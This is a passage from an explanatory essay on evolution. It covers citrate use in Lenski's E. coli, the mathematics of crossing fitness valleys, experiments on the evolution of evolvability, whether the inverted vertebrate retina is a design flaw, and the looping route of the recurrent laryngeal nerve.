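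The citrate users from the replays had switched on *citT* in many ways. Among the 19 that the team examined, eight had duplications, no two with the same boundaries, and six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted in front of the gene. This variety suggests that the earlier mutations had not merely made the copying accident more likely, though a general tendency of the DNA to rearrange may still have contributed.

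No known step in this history lowered fitness. The lineage had earlier become better at using acetate, a waste product of the bacteria, and the benefit of the duplication depended partly on that improvement. The population therefore seems to have taken a detour, like the one in the previous section's three-gene example, rather than crossed a fitness valley. Leon and colleagues add that the lineage had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition from other improvements subsided.

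### The same ability within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained 46 independent mutants that could use citrate within weeks or months. They grew bacteria with citrate as the only food, or with a small supplement of glucose or glycerol that soon ran out. They moved the supplemented cultures to fresh liquid once a week instead of once a day. Six of the mutants came from Lenski's original strain, all within 63 days, and one of these arose in liquid with the same amounts of glucose and citrate as Lenski's. Bacteria without *citT* never gained the ability. The researchers concluded that the long delay was an artefact of Lenski's conditions, and that no new genetic information had evolved.

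In a reply on Lenski's blog, Blount and Lenski disputed the conclusions the new paper drew from the speed it reported, and its criticism of historical contingency, the dependence of evolution on chance events in a lineage's past. Sandwalk (2016), another biology blog, sided with them on both points. In the news report *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor judged the dispute to be more about semantics than science. The transporter was old and only its regulation was new, but the bacteria could grow on citrate in air, which their ancestors could not do.

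The results are compatible. A cell that needs more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate can do so in a weekly cycle but has hardly any chance in a daily one. The direct selection experiment thus explains much of the delay, but not why late samples did better than early ones in Blount's replays, since he treated both alike. Both history and conditions mattered, and a population that looks stuck may need only an environment where the first, weak version of a new ability is an advantage.

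### Crossing a valley without moving into it

When the first mutation is harmful and no detour exists, as in the two-gene trap, a population can still reach the higher peak if the second mutation occurs in one of the few carriers of the first before selection removes them. Theorists call this stochastic tunnelling, and in it the harmful mutation never spreads to most of the population on its own.

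The rate depends on the following quantities in a diploid population, where each individual has two copies of every chromosome. *N* is the number of individuals, *µ*₁ and *µ*₂ are the rates of the two mutations per copy per generation, *δ* is the fitness cost of carrying only the first mutation, and *s* is the fitness advantage of carrying both. Both fitness effects are measured relative to the original genotype, in individuals with one altered copy.

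1. The first mutation arises 2*Nµ*₁ times per generation.
2. Its carriers decline by a fraction *δ* each generation, so each new mutation leaves on average 1 + (1 − *δ*) + (1 − *δ*)² + … = 1/*δ* carriers in total before it disappears.
3. Each of these has a chance *µ*₂ of gaining the second mutation.
4. The resulting pair escapes early loss by chance with a probability of about 2*s*.

The expected number of successful crossings per generation is therefore

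*R* ≈ 2*N* × *µ*₁ × (*µ*₂/*δ*) × 2*s*

and the average wait is 1/*R*. The formula assumes a constant environment, a steady population and a small *s*. The cost must be well above 1/(2*N*), or drift may spread the first mutation to everyone, and well above √(2*sµ*₂), or the carriers will behave as if the mutation cost nothing. The two sites must also lie close together on a chromosome, so that recombination separates them much less often than *s*. With a 1 per cent advantage, that means well under a million letters apart in humans.

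In a population of 10,000 individuals with a mutation rate of one in 100 million at each site, the first mutation arises once in 5,000 generations. If it lowers fitness by 1 per cent, it leaves about 100 carriers, so one such line in a million gains the second mutation. If the two mutations together raise fitness by 1 per cent, one pair in 50 survives. The wait is therefore 5,000 × 1 million × 50, or 250 billion generations. If either mutation can come first with the same loss of fitness, the wait halves to 125 billion generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 3.1 trillion years, over two hundred times the age of the universe.

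The answer changes when many different pairs would produce the same improvement, because the rates add up:

| Pairs that would serve | Average wait, generations | Average wait, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 billion | 3.1 trillion |
| 1,000 | 125 million | 3.1 billion |
| 1 million | 125,000 | 3.1 million |
| 10 million | 12,500 | 310,000 |

A million pairs would require only a thousand possible first mutations, each with a thousand possible partners. Different mutations switched on *citT*, which shows that a single change in function can have many genetic causes. But a pair counts only if its sites are close enough together, and nobody knows how many pairs would produce a given improvement in a brain.

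Large populations help bacteria less than one might expect. With an effective population of 100 million, the same fitness effects, and the lower mutation rate of *E. coli*, about one in 4.5 billion per letter, the wait for one specific pair of mutations is about 50 billion generations. Bacteria gain more from reproducing quickly. At an hour per generation, that wait is about six million years.

### Selection for the ability to evolve

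These calculations assume a fixed mutation rate, but Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) showed in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* that selection can raise the rate specifically where mutations are useful. Wagner (2022) had earlier found little experimental evidence that selection could favour evolvability itself, which is a lineage's capacity to produce useful inherited variation.

The team used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has two forms that suit different conditions. One makes a lot of cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of still liquid, while the other makes none and does well once a mat exists. The team grew four groups of eight lineages. Each lineage had to produce the other form by mutation within six days, then change back within three, repeatedly. The researchers started each round from a single colony of the required form, so the next change always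 needed a new mutation. When a lineage failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Selection therefore worked on individual cells within each tube and on whole lineages over many rounds.

One of the four groups died out. In two others, lineages with broken DNA repair took over, and their mutation rate rose more than 300-fold throughout the genome. In the fourth, the researchers traced more than 500 mutations over three years. At first these affected many genes, but later they concentrated in one regulatory gene, *pflu0185*, whose protein keeps cellulose production off.

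The most successful lineages switched this gene off and on by changing the number of copies of a seven-letter sequence near its start. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so an extra seven letters cause everything after them to be misread and disable the protein. Removing the extra copy, or adding two more, restores the correct reading. The copying machinery slips more easily on repeated sequences, so each added copy made the next change more likely. With five extra copies, such mutations in the gene were over 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor, but the mutation rate elsewhere did not rise. Once lineages used this switch, the share that failed in each round fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

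No step required foresight, because each mutation spread by giving the cell the form it needed at the time. Before the repeats appeared, *pflu0185* had gone through a long series of mutations that alternately disabled and restored its function. Some restored it by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually at 30 times the original rate. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to copying errors, so the first duplication of the seven letters became more likely. The greater ease of mutation was a side effect, but selection among lineages could then act on it.

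The researchers next took bacteria with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Lineages that made the first switch by losing the extra copy could not switch back in time, and all died out. After ten rounds, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16.

The mutable gene prepares a lineage only for changes that its ancestors had repeatedly needed, so *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), the Max Planck Society's announcement, goes too far in presenting the experiment as a challenge to the view that evolution lacks foresight. The result does count against treating a lineage's limits as fixed, because the variants within easy reach depend on the lineage's past, and selection can change them. When cells lost mat-forming through the repeats, 21 per cent of the changes came with additional mutations, against 6 per cent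 when they lost it in other ways. Tests showed that some of the additional mutations raised fitness. Early switching probably left more time for other improvements to spread.

Even a gene that mutates 10,000 times faster does not make every valley passable. If one of the two mutations in the earlier example occurred in such a gene, the wait would fall from 125 billion generations to 12.5 million, which is still over 300 million years for a human-like species. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived and think such strict selection on lineages is probably uncommon in nature. Disease-causing bacteria are the likely exception, since immune systems attack them repeatedly and they carry many similar mutable genes.

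A milder form of selection on lineages occurs without an experimenter to enforce it. In one of Lenski's populations, two bacteria whose mutations eventually took over were at first less fit than two whose mutations died out. Replays of their evolution suggested that the eventual winners had more potential for further improvement.

### Which escapes are open to large animals

Large animals have small populations and long generations, so waiting for one specific pair of mutations is hopeless if the first does noticeable harm. Drift lets them cross some shallow valleys. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that lowers fitness by much less than 0.005 per cent spreads almost as easily as one with no effect. A specific pair that starts with such a mutation would take about 50 million generations, or 1.25 billion years. The small groups Wright had in mind can cross deeper valleys. In an isolated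 group of 100, even the mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent would occasionally spread to everyone by drift, but the complete pair would still take about 17 billion years. Neither route is fast enough to matter for one species unless many mutations would work.

Locally raised mutation rates are even less promising for a brain. The bacterial version evolved through dozens of rounds in which other lineages replaced those that failed, always in response to the same two demands. If each round took a hundred human generations, eighty rounds would take 200,000 years. Nothing suggests that human populations faced two alternating demands of this kind. Unstable repeats can also do great harm. In some families, a three-letter repeat in one gene grows longer and causes Huntington's disease, which destroys brain cells.

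*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which *E. coli* first accumulated mutations in the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein without changing the protein's function. When the researchers then selected for green light, these populations adapted faster and reached higher peaks than populations without the hidden variation. Fruit flies carry such variation too. The protein Hsp90 masks its effects, but under stress the masking fails and unusual body forms appear. Animals can make better use of the variation they already carry because a sexual population can recombine existing mutations, which is much faster than waiting for each to arise again.

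Gene duplication also occurs in animals, and some duplicated genes affect the growth of the human brain. But a spare copy does not guarantee anything new. In another experiment that Li and colleagues review, bacteria with two copies of a fluorescent protein gene accumulated more mutations than bacteria with one, but did not consistently evolve a new colour faster. One of the two copies often stopped working.

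The remaining route is the one the citrate users took, a series of mutations in which each spread for its own reason. None of the steps has to be harmful, and large animals can follow this route too, though slowly when each stage requires one specific mutation. Whether such a route exists depends on what else the species happens to need along the way.

An engineer who could make both mutations in an embryo at once would still need to know which two to make. The human genome has about three billion letters, so there are roughly 40 billion billion possible pairs of single-letter changes, far too many to test one by one.

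## The inverted retina

Turning the human retina round would take far more than two mutations. The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue lining the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells, the photoreceptors, point away from the light and sit behind nerve cells, nerve fibres and blood vessels. All vertebrates share this arrangement, and biologists have long cited it as a mistake that natural selection cannot correct. The case for calling it a mistake looks stronger than it does for the appendix, because octopuses have a similar eye with photoreceptors that point towards the light.

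### What light passes through

Light enters the eye through the cornea and the lens, crosses a clear jelly and reaches the front of the retina. It then meets five layers in turn:

1. Ganglion cells and their long fibres, which carry signals to the brain.
2. A layer of synapses, the contacts through which nerve cells pass signals to each other.
3. Bipolar cells, which relay signals from the photoreceptors to the ganglion cells, and horizontal and amacrine cells, which combine signals from neighbouring parts of the image.
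4. A second layer of synapses.
5. The photoreceptors. Rods work in dim light, while cones work in daylight and distinguish colours. The part that absorbs light, the outer segment, is at the far end of the cell.

Signals travel through these layers in the opposite direction from the light. The ganglion cells' fibres run across the front of the retina to one point, where they leave the eye as the optic nerve. That point has no photoreceptors, so it is a blind spot. A dark sheet called the pigment layer lies behind the photoreceptors, and behind that is the choroid, a dense bed of blood vessels. Müller cells, which support the nerve cells, span most of the retina's thickness.

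Humans and some other primates see fine detail with the fovea, a small pit in the retina. The inner layers lie to the sides of this pit, so light reaches the photoreceptors there directly.

### How the embryo turns the photoreceptors away

The cells on an embryo's surface have an inner end and an outer end. Lamb (2009), in *Evolution of vertebrate retinal photoreception*, shows that the photoreceptors of flies and vertebrates grow their light-absorbing membrane from the same end, which in a surface cell is the outer one. Whether that end finally points towards the light depends on how the sheet of cells folds. In vertebrates it folds as follows, with the later steps as in *Relaxation-expansion model for self-driven retinal morphogenesis*:

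1. A strip along the embryo's back folds inwards and closes into the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The cells' outer ends now face the hollow inside of the tube.
2. On each side of the future brain, the wall of the tube bulges towards the skin and forms a hollow bag, the optic vesicle. The outer ends still face the hollow.
3. The part of the bag nearest the skin folds back into the rest, like the side of a soft ball under a thumb. This produces a cup with two walls, the optic cup. The nearby skin folds in too and forms the lens.
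4. The inner wall of the cup becomes the retina, and the outer wall becomes the pigment layer. The hollow between them closes. The photoreceptors grow their outer segments into what remains of it, against the pigment layer and away from the lens.

An octopus eye forms from skin that folds inwards without first becoming part of a tube. The outer ends of the skin cells therefore line the inside of the cup and face the incoming light.

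However, brain tissue can produce photoreceptors that face the light. Some lizards have a small third eye on top of the head which, like the paired eyes, grows from a hollow bag of brain tissue. The wall nearer the skin becomes a lens and the farther wall becomes the retina, so the photoreceptors point across the hollow towards the light. In the paired eyes, the farther wall becomes the pigment layer instead.

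A mutation could not simply swap the two walls of a paired eye, because the embryo builds them together. *Eye morphogenesis driven by epithelial flow into the optic cup* describes films of zebrafish embryos in which cells move around the rim of the optic cup from the outer wall into the inner one, while the surface facing the lens grows to 4.7 times its original area.

### The charge and the measurable costs

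In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that any engineer would expect photocells to point towards the light, and would laugh at the idea of pointing them away from it. The evolutionary biologist George Williams called the retina's orientation "functionally stupid". Many biologists had made the argument before Lents repeated it in 2015, as Lents recalls in *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023). Creationists have answered by defending the retina as good design, for example in Reasons to Believe's *New Research Highlights Elegant Design in the Inverted Retina*. Whether a reversed retina would see better is a separate question from whether the eye had a designer.

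The blind spot is the most obvious drawback of the inverted retina. In each human eye it is about 5.5 degrees wide, enough to hide ten full moons side by side. People rarely notice it, because the other eye sees the missing part and the brain fills in the gap when one eye is closed. An animal whose eyes look in different directions can't rely on the other eye to see the missing part, but it can move its head or eyes.

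Scattering affects the whole retina except the fovea. *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina* (Franze, Grosche and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier measurements which found that 1 to 5 per cent of incoming light scatters back out of the retina. Total scattering is probably at least twice as high, since tissue scatters light mostly forwards. Most of the light scattered backwards is lost, while light scattered forwards can still reach a photoreceptor, though possibly the wrong one.

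The amount of light that enters an eye grows with the square of the pupil's diameter, so a pupil about 2.6 per cent wider would make up for a loss of 5 per cent. The blur probably has little effect outside the fovea either. A human eye has more than 100 million photoreceptors but only about a million ganglion cells, so away from the fovea each ganglion cell pools signals from many photoreceptors. This pooling would remove much of the finest detail even if the tissue in front were perfectly clear.

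Blood vessels cast shadows on the photoreceptors behind them. Quanta Magazine's *How the Bird Eye Was Pushed to an Evolutionary Extreme* describes how people see these shadows as a branching tree when an optometrist shines a bright light into their eyes. Normally the shadows stay in the same place and the brain ignores them, but the photoreceptors behind the vessels still receive less light.

Nerve fibres in front of the photoreceptors have to be transparent, which limits how fast they can carry signals. In most mammals, the fibres lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up nerve signals, until they leave the eye. Some fibres in bird retinas do have myelin, and *Saltatory axonal conduction in the avian retina* describes this arrangement as a balance between speed, timing, energy use and transparency.

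The most serious harm may come from the way the cup folds. Its two walls press against each other but never fuse, so the retina can detach from the pigment layer. This detachment affects about one person in 10,000 each year and can cause blindness if it isn't treated with surgery. However, most cases occur late in life, when selection is weak. Nobody has measured how much any of these harms reduces the number of offspring.

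### Cells that guide light through the tissue

Franze and colleagues found that Müller cells carry light past much of the tissue that scatters it. They removed the photoreceptors from guinea-pig eyes, shone green laser light through the remaining retina and recorded where it came out. The light emerged in a regular pattern of bright spots. They also recorded the light reflected from intact tissue and saw dark spots of matching size and spacing, 2 to 3 thousandths of a millimetre wide. A dye and an antibody showed that the spots were Müller cells. Rabbit and human retinas reflected light in the same pattern.

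An optical fibre confines light because its core has a higher refractive index than the material around it, which means that light travels more slowly in the core. The team measured an average index of 1.380 in the stalks of Müller cells and 1.358 in nearby nerve cells. Engineers estimate how well a thin fibre guides light from the quantity

*V* = (π*d*/*λ*) × √(*n*₁² − *n*₂²)

where *d* is the fibre's diameter, *λ* is the wavelength of the light, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the refractive indices of the fibre and its surroundings. Franze and colleagues calculated values of 2.6 to 2.9 for red light and 3.6 to 4.0 for blue-green light, high enough for the cells to carry light with little loss. However, the standard deviation of the index in Müller cells was 0.021, nearly as large as the difference from nerve cells. Individual cells may therefore guide light much better or worse than the averages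 suggest.

The researchers also tested single living cells. They used two infrared laser beams to hold a cell between the ends of two optical fibres, then sent visible light from one fibre to the other. Without the cell, the light spread out and much of it missed the second fibre. With the cell in place, up to nine times as much arrived, depending on the angle between the fibres. The cells transmitted light best in the direction it travels in the eye. *Müller Glial Cell-Provided Cellular Light Guidance through the Vital Guinea-Pig Retina* reports a later experiment that extended the result to living tissue, where a narrow beam stayed narrow when it entered through a single Müller cell.

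Each Müller cell has a wide mouth at the front of the retina and narrows towards the photoreceptors. It serves on average one cone and, in humans and guinea pigs, about ten rods. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* describes Amichai Labin and Erez Ribak's 2010 model of how light passes through an array of these funnels. They concluded that the retina's structure is optimal for sharp images. In 2014 Labin, Ribak and two colleagues combined a computer model with measurements on guinea-pig retinas and found that Müller cells also sort light by colour, concentrating green and red light on the cones and letting more of the blue and violet light leak out to the rods. According to Technion's *Color sorting in the retina by natural optical fibers*, this improves daytime vision outside the fovea by up to ten times without harming night vision. The simple formula for *V* suggests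 that the cells would confine blue light more tightly, so the sorting must depend on something the formula leaves out, perhaps the way the cells narrow.

These experiments show that the inverted retina works better than its anatomy suggests, but not that it works better than one whose photoreceptors face the light with nothing in front of them. They compare Müller cells only with the surrounding tissue or with no light guidance. The tenfold figure therefore measures the value of the funnels rather than the orientation, since a reversed retina could also have funnels that gather light for its cones.

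The same is true of a second optical device, found in the cones. Cones contain many mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy but also scatter light. Li explains in *Mitochondria as microlenses in the eye* that the mitochondria in cones form a bundle that acts as a tiny lens, concentrating light on the outer segment. If the cone faced the light, the mitochondria could sit behind the outer segment, out of the light's path.

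The fovea is evidence that the tissue in front of the photoreceptors degrades the image. Where primates need the sharpest vision, the inner layers of the retina are shifted aside, although this requires longer connections between the photoreceptors and the nerve cells they serve. If Müller cells cancelled the tissue's whole effect, this shift would have no optical benefit. But the fovea also shows that evolution could remove most of the degradation where it mattered most without reversing the photoreceptors.

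### What the pigment layer supplies

The case for the inverted arrangement begins with chemistry. The pigment in a photoreceptor contains a small, bent molecule made from vitamin A. The molecule straightens when it absorbs light, and the pigment cannot respond again until it receives another bent one. In most invertebrates, light itself can restore the bent shape. Lamb explains that vertebrate pigment lost this ability, probably as a side effect of a change that made it respond to light more efficiently. Vertebrates instead send the straightened molecules to the pigment layer, where enzymes bend them again even in complete darkness, and the photoreceptors take them back.

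The supply of fresh molecules limits how quickly eyes recover from bright light. Mammalian rods need about 20 minutes to recover fully after light has used up 90 per cent of their pigment. The pigment layer also digests the old tips of the outer segments, which rods replace continually, and passes on oxygen and sugar from the choroid. It has to touch the outer segments to do these jobs well. If the outer segments pointed towards the light, the opaque pigment layer and its blood supply would have to lie in front of them.

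Lamb suggests that this need shaped the eye before it could form images. In this account, early relatives of the vertebrates moved into deep, dim water, where they needed more photoreceptors and a way to renew pigment in the dark. When the optic vesicle folded into a cup, photoreceptors could fill all of one wall while the cells that renewed the pigment occupied the other. Hagfish, which live at great depths, still have light-sensitive organs with this two-walled cup but no sign of optics for forming an image.

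This argument compares the two orientations and favours the inverted one for an eye with vertebrate chemistry. It is weaker for all possible eyes, because many squid hunt in deep water with the other chemistry. Lamb also notes that cones have an additional supply of renewed molecules that involves the Müller cells, so transparent cells in front of the photoreceptors can provide part of the supply. No known vertebrate relies on them for its whole supply.

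### Room inside a small eye

A camera-type eye needs a gap between the lens and the photoreceptors because light must travel some distance to come into focus. In *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina*, Kröger and Biehlmaier (2009) argue that vertebrates use this gap to house the retina's nerve cells. If these cells lay behind the photoreceptors, the eye would have to be larger or have a shorter focal length. Kröger and Biehlmaier accept that the tissue in the gap causes some light loss and blur, but consider the arrangement superior, especially in small eyes.

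The space saved by an inverted retina can be estimated by treating the eye as a sphere, with its photoreceptors at a distance *R* from the centre and its nerve cells in a layer of thickness *t*. Moving this layer behind the photoreceptors would multiply the eye's volume by about (1 + *t*/*R*)³. Franze and colleagues give a thickness of about 0.15 mm for the retina. Using this value for *t*, the volume would grow by 52 per cent in a small fish's eye (*R* = 1 mm), 16 per cent in a rat's eye (*R* about 3 mm) and only 4 per cent in a human eye (*R* about 12 mm).

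So the saving is large for the animals in which the vertebrate eye evolved, and for most newly hatched fish today. It is small for humans, but they inherited the same layout, since a design that is best for a small body can persist long after descendants evolve larger ones.

Baden and Nilsson went further in 2022, arguing that the inverted arrangement offers many benefits that evolution might never have exploited if eyes had started the other way round. For example, nerve cells could accumulate a few at a time in the free space in front of the photoreceptors, each addition slightly improving the signal without requiring the wall of the eye to be rebuilt. This explains how vertebrates came to have such capable retinas, but it leaves open whether an engineer, who would not have to add the cells gradually, could build an equally capable retina with the photoreceptors in front.

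### Why the octopus is an imperfect comparison

Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, reached the same optical solution from very different origins, as Nilsson, in *Evolution of eyes*, observes. Both have a single lens that focuses an image on a curved retina. Behind the lens, they differ in much more than the direction of the photoreceptors:

| | Vertebrate eye | Octopus eye |
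|---|---|---|
| Origin of the retina | Wall of the brain | Skin of the head |
| Photoreceptors point | Away from the light | Towards the light |
| Type of photoreceptor | Rods and cones | The kind found in insect eyes |
| Renewal of pigment | By enzymes, even in darkness | With the help of light |
| First processing of the image | Mostly in the retina | Mostly in the optic lobes of the brain |
| Blind spot | Yes | No |

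The difference in processing matters most. An octopus retina consists mainly of photoreceptors and supporting cells. The photoreceptors send their own fibres out through the back of the eye to two large optic lobes nearby, which contain more than 100 million nerve cells. The octopus therefore has little retinal circuitry to put in front of the photoreceptors or behind them.

Humans could not simply adopt this plan, because with one fibre for every photoreceptor, the optic nerve would need over a hundred times as many fibres as it has. If the fibres kept their present size, the nerve would be more than ten times as thick, or over three centimetres, which is wider than the eye. The eye could hardly turn in its socket. Octopuses avoid the problem because their optic lobes lie close behind their eyes.

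That is a good reason to process images inside the eye, but the processing does not require the nerve cells to lie in front of the photoreceptors. The right comparison for the human retina is an eye with vertebrate circuits behind photoreceptors that face the light, and a nerve of ordinary thickness leaving from the back. No known animal has such an eye at a comparable size and level of processing. We cannot judge how well this design would work from an octopus eye because, as Lents accepts, vertebrate retinas have sophisticated adaptations that cephalopods lack.

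### A possible origin in a single eye

Vertebrate eyes have kept their basic plan for a very long time. Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors separated from other vertebrates around 500 million years ago, but they have the same retinal layers and the same five classes of nerve cell (Lamb, *Evolution of Phototransduction, Vertebrate Photoreceptors and Retina*). Wang, Zhang and colleagues sorted lamprey retinal cells by their active genes and found 74 types, many of which also occur in mice, chickens and zebrafish (*Molecular characterization of the sea lamprey retina illuminates the evolutionary origin*, 2024).

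In February 2026 George Kafetzis, Michael Bok, Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson proposed an explanation of how this retina came to grow from the brain. *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry*, the preprint of their paper, starts from the retina's odd combination of two ancient families of light-sensitive cell. Rods and cones belong to the family that other animals typically have in the middle of the head, where it does not form images. Ganglion, amacrine and horizontal cells seem to descend from the family that forms the paired eyes of most other animals.

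The proposed history begins nearly 600 million years ago with a worm-like animal that lived half buried in the sea floor and filtered food from the water. It had little use for paired eyes and lost them, but kept a patch of light-sensitive cells from both families on top of its head. The patch distinguished day from night and up from down. Zimmer (2026) explains that when the animal's descendants began to swim, a cup formed on each side of the patch and responded to the direction of light. The two cups later moved to the sides of the head and became image-forming eyes. The middle of the patch became the pineal gland, which still senses light directly in many fish.

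The evidence comes mainly from comparing living animals, and includes similarities between the cells of the retina and those of the pineal gland. Lund University's *One‑eyed creature gave rise to our modern eyes* presents the history as a finding, but Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist who did not take part in the research, told Zimmer that "the jury is still out". Shekhar suggested comparing the two organs' cells in many species, and Baden's group has begun making the comparison in zebrafish. Fossils suggest that some vertebrates 518 million years ago had a second pair of eyes, with lenses, on top of the head, a complication the proposal did not predict.

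Other researchers have proposed different histories. Lamb's 2009 account begins with paired patches that grew outwards in dim water. Carreras (2018) argues in *The inverted retina and the evolution of vertebrates* that the retina was already inverted in an ancestor resembling the lancelet, a small fish-like animal without a backbone. The light-sensitive cells in the lancelet's simple eye face away from the light.

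If Kafetzis and colleagues are right, vertebrates have a retina made of brain tissue because their ancestors lost an older pair of eyes and evolved new ones from what remained in the middle of the head. This would be a clear case of Jacob's tinkering. It would not fully explain the inversion, because the third eye of lizards also comes from the middle of the head, yet its photoreceptors face the light. None of these histories shows that the inverted retina is a bad design.

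### The bird retina that lives without oxygen

Birds show how far selection can reduce one of the drawbacks without changing the layout. The inner half of their retina, the part in front of the photoreceptors, has no blood vessels to cast shadows or scatter light. For centuries anatomists assumed it received oxygen from the pecten, a comb-shaped organ full of blood vessels that sticks out into the jelly of the eye. Christian Damsgaard and colleagues tested this assumption in an eight-year study published in January 2026.

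Researchers inserted tiny sensors into the retinas of anaesthetised zebra finches, pigeons and chickens, and found no oxygen in the inner retina. The outer retina receives oxygen from the choroid behind it. The team then mapped the activity of thousands of genes across thin slices of tissue. According to Aarhus University's *Bird retinas function without oxygen*, genes for breaking down sugar without oxygen were highly active in the inner layers. Genes for proteins that transport sugar and lactate, a waste product of this process, were highly active in the pecten. The researchers concluded that the pecten delivers sugar to the retina and removes the waste.

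Without oxygen, the cells of a bird's inner retina get only about 2 molecules of ATP, their usual fuel, from each molecule of sugar. With oxygen, they would get about 30 more. Quanta Magazine reports that the inner retina takes up about 2.5 times as much radioactively labelled sugar as other parts of the bird's brain. If the rest of the brain burns its sugar with oxygen, these figures imply that the inner retina gets only about a sixth as much energy as the same amount of brain tissue. It may need less, because the photoreceptors, which use a lot of energy, are in the half of the retina that has oxygen. In The Transmitter's *Inner retina of birds powers sight sans oxygen*, the physiologist Michael Berenbrink calls the proposed supply system "still a hypothesis" and wants measurements of how much energy it provides.

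The team found normal oxygen levels in the retinas of turtles and caimans, so the system probably evolved in the dinosaur lineage that led to birds. Damsgaard argues that it improved eyesight by allowing the retina to become thicker and hold more cells without vessels in the light path. This is plausible, though nobody can observe what selection favoured in dinosaurs. *The Full Globin Repertoire of Turtles Provides Insights into Vertebrate Globin Evolution* lists guinea pigs, wallabies and turtles among the animals that, like birds, have no vessels in the inner retina.

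If Damsgaard is right about the benefit, blood vessels in the light path impaired birds' vision enough for selection to favour a vessel-free retina that uses sugar inefficiently. A retina with its nerve cells behind the photoreceptors would not face this trade-off, because vessels could run among the nerve cells without blocking any light.

### Would a reversed retina be better?

The inverted retina is probably not a flaw in a very small eye. It saves a lot of space, and its drawbacks are mostly optical ones that a few hundredths of a millimetre of clear tissue would keep small. For a large eye like the human one, a better design is easy to imagine. Putting the circuits and their vessels behind the photoreceptors would remove the blind spot, the shadows and the scattering, and would add only about 4 per cent to the eye's volume. But nobody has worked out how the outer segments in this design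 would obtain fresh pigment molecules and dispose of their old tips without an opaque layer in front, so it is likely but unproven that the inverted retina is a flaw in large eyes.

Every vertebrate has kept the inverted retina, which SPIE's article takes as a sign that the arrangement is efficient, but a lineage stuck on a local peak would keep it too. A fitness valley explains its persistence better than lack of time does, since vertebrates have had about 500 million years. A lizard embryo can make a light-facing retina from brain tissue by using the other wall of the vesicle. But in a paired eye, a partial switch would put photoreceptors where they had no pigment layer to touch and leave the nerve fibres without a route to the brain. An animal with such an eye would see worse than its relatives, even if its remote descendants might see well. The early steps in development are even harder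 to change because many later steps depend on the folding of the cup, a difficulty called entrenchment.

The known drawbacks for humans are small: the loss of a few per cent of the light outside the fovea, a blind spot that the other eye covers, some shadows and an uncommon disease. None of them prevents rods from detecting single photons or the fovea from resolving fine detail. Natural selection has reduced the drawbacks through light guides, tiny lenses, a fovea and, in birds, retinal tissue that survives without oxygen, all of which could evolve in small steps.

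For years, most image sensors in digital cameras had their metal wiring in front of the light-sensitive part, the arrangement that Dawkins thought engineers would laugh at. Sensors were easier to manufacture that way. From about 2009, manufacturers began selling large numbers of sensors that they had turned over and ground thin so that light entered from the back. Sony said this roughly doubled the sensitivity of its sensors. A reversed human retina would gain much less, because nerve cells, unlike metal, are nearly transparent. Camera makers could also finish and test the new sensor while still selling the old one, whereas every intermediate form of an eye has to work in a living animal.

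## The recurrent laryngeal nerve

The inverted retina is hard to judge because no known animal has a comparable eye with the photoreceptors facing the light. The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box, allows a better comparison. Nearly everyone has two of these nerves, one on each side, and both run from the brain past the throat, turn under a large artery and go back up. But in about one person in 140, the right nerve still works despite going straight to the throat.

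### Down to the chest and back

The larynx, or voice box, sits at the top of the windpipe. Its muscles close the airway during swallowing, open it wide during hard breathing and, in many animals, produce the voice. The nerve fibres for most of these muscles leave the brainstem in the vagus, a large nerve on each side of the neck, and run down past the larynx. On the left, they continue into the chest, leave the vagus, turn under the arch of the aorta (the body's main artery) and run back up between the windpipe and the oesophagus. On the right, they turn higher up, under the subclavian artery, which supplies the arm.

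Another branch of the vagus, the superior laryngeal nerve, takes a much more direct route to the larynx. It controls one of the laryngeal muscles and carries sensation from the lining above the vocal folds. So the position of the larynx does not require its nerves to take a long route.

In humans the detour is short. Baratela, Mayer and Baptista, in *Development and cross-sectional morphology of the recurrent laryngeal nerves in human fetuses*, give adult lengths of 4 to 9 cm on the right and 6 to 13 cm on the left, counting only the part after the nerve leaves the vagus. The other lengths in this table are for whole fibres:

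| Animal | Length of the longest fibres to the larynx |
|---|---|
| Horse | Up to 2.5 m |
| Giraffe | Nearly 5 m |
| *Supersaurus*, a long-necked dinosaur | At least 28 m (inferred) |

The horse figure comes from *Recognising the potential of large animals for modelling neuromuscular junction physiology* (Cahalan, Boehm and colleagues, 2022), which describes these fibres as the longest motor fibres in the animal. The dinosaur figure is inferred from bones. One neck vertebra of *Supersaurus* is 138 cm long, and scaling up the complete neck of its relative *Diplodocus* to match gives a neck of at least 14 m. All living four-limbed vertebrates have the looped nerve, so *Supersaurus* very probably had it too, and the nerve's fibres would have run the length of the neck twice.

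Nerve cells of that length seem possible. The largest blue whales probably have sensory cells about 30 m long running from the tail to the brainstem, although nobody has traced one from end to end. The whale's cells are long because its tail is far from its brain, whereas the dinosaur's larynx was probably less than a metre from its brain.

### How the descending heart pulls the nerve down

The loop forms in the early embryo, which has a series of ridges called pharyngeal arches on each side of its throat. Each arch has its own nerve supply and its own artery, called an aortic arch. In fish, several of these arches support the gills. The nerve that will supply the larynx passes the artery of the sixth arch on the side nearer the tail. This route is short at first because the heart lies just below the throat and the embryo has hardly any neck. According to Futurism's *Evolutionary Proof*,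 the nerve in our fish-like ancestors ran directly from the brain, past the heart, to the gills.

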